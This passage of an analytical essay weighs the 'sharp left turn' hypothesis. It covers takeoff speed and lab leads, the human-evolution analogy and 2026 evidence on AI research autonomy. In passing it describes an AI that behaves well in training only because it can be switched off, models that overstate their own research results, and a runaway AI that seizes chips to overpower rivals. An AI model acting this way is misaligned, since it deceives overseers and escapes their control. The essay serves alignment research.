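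| Lead | Ratio of time horizons | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

If the doubling time were 3.6 days, a three-month lead would amount to about 25 doublings, or a ratio of more than 30 million. If ability instead rose in a true step, the leader would have the new ability for three months while the follower did not have it at all. A sudden takeoff produces a single winner by turning the ordinary gap between two competitors into an enormous difference in ability.

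The ratios in the table are much harder to interpret than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

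Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size, like the degrees on a thermometer, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another in general. A ratio of 1.8 also doesn't mean 1.8 times the power, because it leaves out how many copies each side can run, how fast they work, how many chips and factories their owners control, and how well everyone else has defended themselves. A follower with ten times as many chips might be stronger than the leader, and a very small lead might be decisive if only the leader could break into its rivals' computers.

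A kink, a point where the curve becomes steeper, would increase the advantage a lead gives, even without a jump. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and the doubling time halves to 1.8 months once a company reaches a certain level. When both have passed that level, the leader's horizon is 3.2 times the follower's instead of 1.8 times, though the follower is still only three months behind. A kink is most dangerous if the follower never finds whatever made the leader faster, because the ratio then keeps growing, from 1.8 to about 18 after a year.

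### A new paradigm from a small team

In June 2025 Byrnes argued that measurements of today's models may be a poor guide to takeoff, because the dangerous AI will be of a different kind. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that he did not expect large language models ever to reach superintelligence, but expected a learning algorithm closer to the brain's to do so. He cited the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists and is simple enough to fit in a small genome.

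He guessed that an AI of this kind could train from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of groups would be able to build one. He based his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of further research partly on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models learn quickly by imitating human writing, but imitation helps them less as they approach what humans already know. An AI that has to work everything out for itself is more like AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled player and very little more to take far beyond it.

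Going from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one would then take between zero and two years, and wouldn't require recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's qualitative formula, the rate of improvement equals the effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a fast takeoff comes from a huge increase in effort, whereas Byrnes expects it to come from a sharp drop in difficulty.

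Byrnes expected a single winner even if AI went through several intermediate stages. Christiano had suggested that aligned AIs could use up the opportunities that a misaligned one would need, such as poorly secured chips or unexploited ways to make money. Byrnes replied that a much more capable AI would find opportunities its predecessors could not. He thought that, whether there were three stages or five, at least one would open up enough new opportunities for the newest AI to overpower all the earlier ones.

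This last step is the weakest part of his argument. If tens of thousands of groups can train such an AI, several might do so within weeks of one another, especially once the method becomes known. Byrnes answered that power brings more power, since the first AI to steal some chips can use them to steal others. Whether that works depends on how much the first AI can gain in those few weeks, which he does not estimate.

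One commenter gave a probability of about 3% to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. The estimate also assumes that no larger and richer group has already built powerful AI, and that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. The commenter would have gone slightly higher out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely. The estimate is of little use for judging milder versions, such as one where the team has a thousand chips and six months.

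The same commenter expected a takeoff of between six months and a few years, but still gave about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one at any time before extreme superintelligence. They expected takeoff to be gradual because new technologies usually work badly before they work well, and because people tend to achieve things first with a lot of computing power and only later with less. They also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, because the basement picture had not predicted it. They judged that this evidence favoured the gradual view by about two to one, which would lower someone's confidence in the basement picture from 90% to about 82%.

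Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like programming software or a search engine, which now looks wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This removes one reason to think language models will stall, but a better algorithm could still exist. Language models might even find it, in which case the companies with the most computing power would have the best chance of finding it first.

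### What recent progress looks like

So far, the main change has been a faster rate of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good reasons to expect much larger reinforcement learning runs to produce very fast progress that year. By August he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The current doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

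The research group Epoch AI found a similar change in its own capability index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that did not use extended reasoning. Epoch AI later warned that the acceleration might not be general, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR has also found evidence that the gains may not be general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This is some evidence against Claim 1a, that all of a system's abilities generalize together.

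The sharpest change in trend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, that OpenAI had tested on code excluded from their training. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

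The kink may have an ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and got two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, the kink is partly due to this backlog, and the slope should ease once the backlog clears. Two broader capability indices show no matching break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes a METR research note that tentatively suggests this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

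Even a lasting increase in the rate of progress need not give one company a lasting lead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist examined the capability trends of the two leading American companies separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. Each company seems to have sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning was the cause in both cases. If so, Anthropic took little more than a year to find the same advantage for itself.

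A feedback loop could still produce much faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI does more research, more research labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress speeds up by itself only if the whole loop is strong enough. The doubling of speed at Anthropic convinced Davidson that the first link is strong, but he still thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the second. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

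Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. This makes Byrnes's scenario a little more plausible, since a small team can have an idea but can't build a huge data centre. The usual size of the gains supports the scenario less. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead in algorithms is worth about 1.6 times as much computing power (6^0.25), so a rival could make up the difference by using about 60% more chips.

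Leads between public models are short. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best commercial ones. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On METR's current trend those lags would give ratios of about 1.8 and 3.1, although Raschka used a different index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data directly and found a lag of about 4.4 months and a ratio of 1.74. That ratio is lower than Kimi's, despite the longer lag, because commercial models double only every 5.5 months in Mozilla's fit. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.3.

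Neither comparison includes unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company had its best model six months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival three months behind in public had no stronger unreleased model, the real lead would be nine months and the ratio about 5.7. The longer companies hold back their strongest models, the harder it is to tell from public results whether one company is increasing its lead.

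## What does human evolution show about the hypothesis?

AI progress has accelerated without a sudden jump so far, so the case for expecting one rests heavily on human evolution. Soares called it the one real example of intelligence developing. He took from it that human abilities shot far ahead of other animals' and that humans did not adopt genetic success as their goal. Yudkowsky and Soares used the analogy again in their 2025 book. According to a critical reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that an AI's preferences will be as hard to predict as the human love of ice cream or the peacock's tail would have been.

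Genetic success here means inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece or nephew carries about a quarter, so helping a sister raise two extra children counts as much as having one extra child. In the analogy, natural selection is the outer optimizer and the human brain is the inner one.

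Soares pointed out that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They can't reason about genes, so they could hardly do either for the sake of fitness. Humans can reason about genes, but they did not adopt fitness as their purpose when they learned what it was, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Soares expected an AI's goals to fail in the same way, staying as training had left them while the AI's understanding grew.

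Nate Soares wrote that the leap in capability and the failure of alignment would come "in the same stroke", but Yudkowsky's chronology of the human case separates them. Yudkowsky placed the invention of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability, and thought that people were still serving their genes fairly well at that point. Their goals diverged from genetic fitness with a later burst of technology, which included contraception. Fifty thousand years is only about 2,500 generations, so both changes were fast by the standards of natural selection. But human ability would have been rising for hundreds of lifetimes before anyone could have seen the divergence.

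### Pope's account of the jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepted that human abilities had jumped but argued that the cause has no counterpart in AI training. In most species, he wrote, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Natural selection slightly changes the species' genes, and the next generation starts learning from scratch. Human culture changed this by letting each generation start with part of what the last one knew.

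A rough calculation shows how much learning had been wasted. Suppose a brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so that a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes lasting human knowledge, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes (1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000). Pope thought the true ratio might be higher, because one brain update probably captures more information than one step of natural selection.

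On this account, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, but this made little difference until their learning could accumulate across generations, so no sudden jump in intelligence was needed.

AI developers don't leave such a large reserve unused. To imitate evolution, a company would have to train a model for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to the training code and start again. Instead, companies put most of their computing power into one large run. Pope doubted that OpenAI had spent as much on tuning GPT-4's design as on its final training run. Researchers have experimented with nested training, in which an outer process shapes an inner one, but a well-known method of this kind used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

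Companies train each new model from scratch, but even recovering all the training of earlier models would gain them very little compared with what humans gained from culture. Each leading model uses several times the computing power of the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on).

Pope wrote that to repeat the human case for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compared this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, since other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the resulting explosions.

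### Culture as a second search

Kulveit considered this history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on much more than genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers influence their young through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit interpreted them as a mechanism for copying behaviour. If animals could already pass on behaviour this way, it is odd that such a great advantage went unused until humans evolved.

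Pope's arithmetic makes this puzzle worse. With 1.2 billion brain updates in a generation, culture would keep pace with genes if each animal passed on just one update's worth of learning, or half a second, in its whole life. Young chimpanzees surely gain more than that when they learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, yet chimpanzees have no science, so the ability to pass on learning can't have been the only thing missing.

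A commenter on Kulveit's reply defended a modified version of Pope's account. In this version, speech carries far more information than any of the other channels, and a learner can imitate a technique without understanding why it works. Animals lacked a way to keep improving on what earlier generations had learned. A beaver that inherits a dam, for instance, hasn't learned to build a better one. This version fits the evidence better, but it changes the explanation, because a channel that carries more information no longer guarantees a jump. Byrnes similarly stressed that a population must select good ideas and build on them as well as pass them on.

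Kulveit argued instead that culture began a second evolutionary search, which ran across many brains at once and continued when any one person died. People vary ideas and copy some more than others, so successful ideas spread and change. Like an epidemic, an idea spreads when each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average. This search ran faster than genetic evolution and found large advantages, such as fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists.

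The two accounts have different implications for AI. Kulveit imagined a world in which reciting a particular 128-bit string lets a human ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The ancestors might already have been able to teach one another well and lacked only the string. Their progress would then jump when somebody stumbled on it, and nobody could have predicted the jump by measuring their ability to teach. Kulveit claimed only that nobody knows enough to rule out that culture began this way. Genes have since evolved for some ten thousand generations in a world shaped by culture, so modern children's ability to learn may be a result of culture rather than its original cause.

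Kulveit also doubted that AI is free of Pope's bottleneck. In 2023, if a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model couldn't recall it in another chat. A company that runs a million copies of a model has a million separate learners, and what they work out in conversations is lost unless somebody stores it or trains on it. This loss resembles the waste that Pope described in animals, although it occurs after training. Pope's comparison of computing budgets doesn't measure the loss, so the benefit of removing it could be much smaller than the benefit humans got from culture, or still very large.

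### How much one example can show

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argued that human history must count in favour of the hypothesis, because almost everyone would have counted the opposite history against it. In that history, civilization would have emerged through millions of years of steady progress, and humans would consciously devote themselves to spreading their genes.

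Pope replied that the alternative history was close to impossible. He argued that, given how natural selection works, a jump was bound to follow once learning could pass between generations. Since the jump would have happened whether or not the hypothesis was true, it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

Let G be the claim that optimizers in general tend to produce sudden jumps in ability, and J the human jump. Both arguments are valid, but they differ on how likely J was if G is false. Learning of J multiplies the odds of G by P(J | G) ÷ P(J | not G). Suppose J was certain if G is true. Someone who gives J a 10% chance if G is false should multiply the odds by 10. Pope puts both probabilities at about 1, so for him the odds don't change. Someone who gives these two views equal weight would put P(J | not G) at about 55% and multiply the odds by 1.8. Kulveit's objections make Pope's explanation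 less certain, so they restore some of the analogy's force, but they are not evidence that G is true.

Pope thought that AI could still take off quickly by other routes. AI systems might do AI research, or they might gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results. He expected either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly put to use learning that had previously been wasted. He also expected alignment methods to keep working. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the 88 pairings would cause a catastrophic conflict. The main exception was techniques for examining a network's internal structure, since a new design might require new ones. He considered it riskier for AI systems to gather their own training data than to do AI research,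 because a model gets its values mostly from data.

Mowshowitz thought both routes were very similar to culture. He compared AI systems that train better AI systems to people who work out how to teach other people, and he thought many copies of a human-level AI researcher working at machine speed could accelerate research by orders of magnitude. He was not reassured by techniques that work on current models, because the hypothesis predicts that they will fail on more capable ones. Pope replied that a fast takeoff is a sharp left turn only if alignment also breaks.

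AI systems have since begun to contribute substantially to AI research, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace supports Mowshowitz's claim that this feedback matters. But a doubling is far smaller than the 100,000-fold change in Pope's calculation.

### Contraception and training runs

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares had returned to the second half of the analogy. He imagined an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculations that would be better at finding safe places with plenty of food. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept, even if it meant being killed and replaced by a machine devoted to spreading its genes. Most people would refuse. They love their children, but would still love them if the children somehow replaced their own genes with silicon.

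One commenter added that evolutionary psychologists had abandoned the idea that animals maximize fitness by the late 1980s. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead described animals as having a collection of specialized adaptations, each responding to something like food, mates or kin. These things usually correlated with fitness in the past, so animals could reproduce successfully without representing fitness in their brains.

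Soares distinguished this observation from his more controversial claim that the future would be bad if an AI's goals included human good only in the way that human goals include fitness. He reasoned that an optimizer often ends up at an extreme, where two goals that agreed in ordinary conditions call for very different actions. The human case shows that goals can differ from a training objective, but it doesn't show how much an AI's goals would differ from its own objective.

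Pope denied that contraception was even the right kind of example. Each person is a new learner whose brain trains throughout life on what it experiences, so evolution did not train people in the ancestral environment and then deploy them in the modern one. Ancient and modern humans therefore differ like two models trained with the same code on different data. In the earlier maze example, one trained agent moves from red doors to blue ones. The human case, on Pope's view, is like a second agent that learns from scratch in a maze with blue doors.

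This is a good objection to using the human case as a direct test of generalization, but people also change their behaviour within one lifetime. Many of the women who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up and formed their desires before it existed, and they used it in a way that reduced their fitness. Because their brains were still learning, they are a closer match for an AI that keeps learning after deployment than for a model with fixed weights.

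Mowshowitz found the idea of fresh training runs worrying in its own right. If what a person ends up wanting depends on the details of their training, the same will be true of an AI. Developers will train more capable systems on new data with new methods, so good results from one run may be weak evidence about the next.

### Whether fitness was ever the goal

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. When soot darkened English cities, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, so dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, pale moths recovered. Selection favoured each colour in turn and was not training moths to have any constant trait.

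Sotala illustrated the point with a breeder who prefers pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder chooses all of the moths with two copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. The fitness of the pale variant is 45 (5,400 ÷ 120), against 32.5 for the dark one. The breeder was selecting for colour, and these fitness values only measure how strong that selection was.

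Sotala argued that evolution selected humans for wanting sex, wanting children and caring for them, among other things, and that people still want all of these. People also limited their families before contraception. In a study he cited of Ayoreo foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have fewer children than farmers, whose children can help with the work, so modern people may be weighing their old desires much as their ancestors did. He took this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about people would keep caring about them.

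A critic answered that nobody had claimed the old desires would disappear. Those desires used to produce many descendants and now produce fewer because conditions have changed. Similarly, an AI might keep the same goal but please people during training only because they can switch it off, then behave very differently once they can't. Sotala accepted this argument but rejected the stronger claim that human history gives reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable.

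He also saw an advantage for AI developers, who can keep their objective constant, whereas what natural selection rewards keeps changing. A constant objective helps less than it appears to, because the reward in the maze was also constant and the agent could still have learned the wrong goal.

### Humans as an evolutionary success

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judged evolution's success by how many copies of a species' genes exist. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. A true alignment failure would have been extinction. If intelligence commonly led to that, Cannell expected archaeologists to find the ruins of earlier civilizations, perhaps built by dinosaurs whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. The absence of such ruins is only weak evidence against this, since there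 would also be none if no earlier species had become that intelligent.

Commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, rather than large species as such. One of them described a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours but which lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads. Suppose carriers always have 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene reduces everyone's reproduction by 20% once the whole population carries it. The gene will still spread, because carriers always have the advantage over their neighbours. Once everyone carries it, they reproduce at 84% of the original rate (1.05 × 0.8), and a population that had only just been replacing itself will shrink.

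Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and that organisms have evolved defences against many selfish genes. That is true, but his critics thought the great majority of selection happens within a population. By that standard, a person who could raise five children but chooses to have one is failing, no matter how large the human population is.

Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, proposed a wider standard, in which natural selection favours whatever continues to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. Humans may spread to other galaxies, which would be a remarkable success by that standard, but Grace also saw a large risk that they would destroy themselves first.

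One commenter replied that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so it's no surprise that humans pursue them. This seriously weakens the argument that human success is reassuring about AI. A species that survives and spreads while caring little about its genes looks a lot like the system in Soares's OpenMind example, which kept only the behaviour useful for almost any purpose.

Even by Cannell's count, the success may not last. Most countries now have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number needed to replace the population. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concedes that a future population collapse could leave human genes worse off than if people had remained hunter-gatherers, but considers this far from certain. Selection could correct the decline by favouring people who strongly want children. Mowshowitz noted that this kind of correction worked better when culture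 changed slowly. Celibate religious communities, for example, stayed small. Natural selection needs many generations to respond, whereas AI developers can retrain a model in months if they notice the problem and still control the model.

### The story of Ev

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to be a close guide. He replaced the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a minor goddess who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food that grows stronger with hunger. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until it works well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

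The parts of the story correspond to AI development as follows:

| Story | AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers |
| Innate drives | The rewards that programmers choose |
| A person's learning during life | Training |
| An adult, who continues to learn | A trained AI that continues to learn |
| 100,000 years without Ev | AI systems working without detailed human approval |

Ev finds people playing video games indoors because she gave them a drive to explore, and eating ice cream because she gave them a taste for sugar. Some dislike the appetite she designed and take Ozempic to reduce it, and many use hormonal birth control. Her tests had gone well even though none of the people in them had heard of genetic fitness. Their lack of an explicit desire for fitness mattered much more once their descendants could remake their surroundings.

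The story avoids several of Pope's objections. Ev chose the drives deliberately, as programmers might. Nobody retrained humanity to want video games, and Byrnes assumes that 5,000 generations are too few for important new genetic changes. Humans created the new conditions themselves, because each invention gave them options that Ev had never tested. An AI that discovers new technology would likewise create conditions that its developers hadn't tested. Byrnes also disputed Pope's view that there was a single jump, which ended when culture began. He expected Ev to be even more surprised if she left for another 100,000 years and then returned.

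He was careful to say that Ev is surprised, not that she is disappointed. If future medicine replaced DNA with a different molecule that resists cancer, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had meant by fitness, and the story could be written either way. The story therefore supports the claim that designers will fail to predict what their creations do, but leaves open how bad the result will be.

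Ev's long absence is the weakest part of the comparison. Developers can watch an AI, inspect its internal workings and correct it without waiting until it has transformed the world. Byrnes acknowledged that supervision during operation could make a large difference. He had less confidence in testing beforehand, because even after seeing a great deal of human behaviour, nobody can predict what humanity will be like in the far future. The story is a reasonable warning about AI systems that run for a long time without correction, but it applies much less to systems whose developers intervene every few weeks.

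### Whose abilities and whose goals?

Human abilities jumped with almost no change to the individual brain. Pope wrote that evolution changed the brain's design very little while culture carried humans far beyond their ancestors, and Byrnes began Ev's experiment with people of roughly modern intelligence. Today's aerospace engineer would not have built rockets if she had grown up alone 100,000 years ago. If Ev had watched one such person for a lifetime, very little would have surprised her. Pope and Kulveit disagree about why culture took off, but in both accounts the new abilities belonged to a population whose members learned from one another.

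Individual brains still mattered, because groups of chimpanzees have not produced anything similar. Human brains first had to pass some threshold of ability, and a defender of the single-system picture could identify the sharp left turn with an AI passing that threshold. But passing it did not give any individual human mastery of physics and engineering, and it still took tens of thousands of years and a great many people to reach the Moon.

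An AI that runs indefinitely and keeps everything it learns might not need other minds to do what human culture did. No human has ever been able to try this, so human history neither supports nor excludes it, and any evidence for it would have to come from AI.

The goals half of the analogy has a different unit, the individual. An individual's relative fitness is its reproductive success divided by the population's average, or w ÷ w̄. The average relative fitness in a population is therefore always w̄ ÷ w̄ = 1, however well or badly the species is doing. Byrnes credits Sotala with noticing this problem in the story of Ev, who could not have wanted to raise everyone's relative fitness at once. She could only have wanted each person to do as well as possible given what everyone else was doing.

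If natural selection had produced perfect fitness maximizers, their goals would have conflicted. Each would have worked for its own genes and helped relatives according to how many of those genes they shared. This differs from the case of a developer who wants every copy of a model to pursue the same aims. In the contraception example, many people each fail to maximize their own genetic fitness, which is a different quantity for each person. Soares's analogy attributes to one AI both the abilities of a population and a failure of goals that occurred in its individual members.

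Human goals also diverged from genetic fitness partly through a collective process. Celibate life reduces the fitness of those who adopt it, but the idea spreads through teaching, and a monastery can last for centuries by recruiting other people's children. Kulveit described culture as a powerful search process that was misaligned with genetic evolution, and observed that evolution had kept the brains of every other species mostly aligned. If he is right, the human example is as much about what happens when learners begin to influence one another as about what happens inside a single learner.

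The analogy is therefore modest evidence for Claim 1, that abilities will generalize far, and for a weak form of Claim 2, in which old goals have new and unwanted effects. Neither claim depends on there being a single AI system. The human precedent offers almost no support for Soares's separate claim that one AI could threaten the world "singlehandedly". Humans took control of the planet from other animals while fighting, trading and competing among themselves, and no person or tribe ever held all of that power. Rivalry among humans does not protect other animals, such as chimpanzees that lose their forest to competing logging companies.

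## Has a sharp left turn begun in current AI models?

Human history can't show whether a single AI could do what a whole culture did, or whether it would stay aligned if it did, so better evidence has to come from AI models. In a sharp left turn, a model's abilities jump suddenly and its alignment fails at the same time. A model that suddenly mastered chemistry but stayed obedient would show only that abilities can jump. If a model began lying to its users without becoming more capable, that would be a more ordinary alignment problem.

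### What would count as evidence

Soares wrote in advance that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind, partly so he could point back to this when people asked him to reconsider. He compared such answers to chimpanzees' ability to learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. That ability doesn't mean a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than a similarly enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes.

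The hypothesis is testable in principle, because a superintelligent AI that had stayed aligned throughout would refute it. Soares agreed that this would convince him, but the evidence would come too late to affect his work. The hypothesis rules out very little that could be observed before such an AI exists.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, objected that people who worry about alignment often count a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it's easy. This is inconsistent with probability theory, although the two kinds of evidence can have different weights. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in a test if alignment is hard and a 5% chance if it isn't. If someone starts out 50% confident that alignment is hard, one failure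 should raise that to 67%, while one clean result should lower it only to 49%. Twenty independent clean results would lower it to 25%.

Soares can avoid this conclusion by holding that the two chances are equal until the turn arrives. But then misbehaviour in today's models doesn't support his hypothesis either.

### Byrnes's test

Byrnes offered a more usable test in January 2025. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he treated the turn as the start of open-ended autonomous learning, in which a system generates ideas, selects the good ones and keeps building on them. His example was a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them new data.

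Selection is the hardest of these steps to automate. A chess program can learn by playing itself because the rules determine who won. A mathematics program can learn similarly from a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof. No comparable check exists for economics, military strategy or running a business. People make progress in those fields partly by experiment and partly by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice.

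He therefore required a system to do all this in any field, and judged that no public model did so to a significant degree. A chatbot could often tell that an idea was wrong, but it couldn't then delete the idea from its permanent knowledge, as a scientist or the editors of a textbook can.

Faster progress doesn't meet this standard. In the comments, Byrnes pointed out that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone upgrading their brains, whereas language models improve because engineers supply more data and better training. If AI systems took over the engineers' work, they would resemble early humans breeding more intelligent children, which isn't how humans advanced. Byrnes concluded that the turn "hasn't even started". He expected it to happen more gradually than within a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

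Unlike a test that requires Soares's superintelligent AI, this one can give a result before any disaster. But it covers only half of the hypothesis, since a system could learn autonomously and still do what its developers want.

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that a proof assistant can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

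Claude clearly generated important ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Alpöge about the work. He wrote that he had planned to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and had guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain, and Claude suggested, for instance, making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X.

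The work also accumulated in a library of checked Lean files, which outlasts any conversation. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) puts the number of files at 175,000. Byrnes, by contrast, had written that models could build on what they learned only within one conversation or through further training.

The proof assistant Lean could do much of the selecting, though, and Byrnes had discounted such cases in advance. In January 2025 he joked that AI might have proved a famous conjecture since he last checked the news, and argued that success with a proof assistant would not show the general ability he had in mind. Applying the same argument to an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be consistent with that position.

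Alpöge's part in the work also makes it harder to tell how much Claude could have done alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are less famous but are better evidence of autonomy.

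AI research has no equivalent of Lean, although experiments provide some feedback. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen it. After running experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain and Fable achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the technique.

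The models' reports also overstated their results. This suggests that the models have trouble selecting good ideas as well as generating them, because a system that overrates its own ideas will build on bad ones.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a similar outcome in two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Hong (2026) tested more ordinary work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index.

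By late 2026, models could generate, select and accumulate ideas in formal mathematics, sometimes with expert guidance, but not reliably in fields without an automatic checker. Kinniment and colleagues measured rapid growth in time horizons, but mostly on software tasks, so their results don't show whether this gap is closing. Models have moved much closer to Byrnes's standard since January 2025, but they don't yet meet it in every field.

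### Can language models pass the test?

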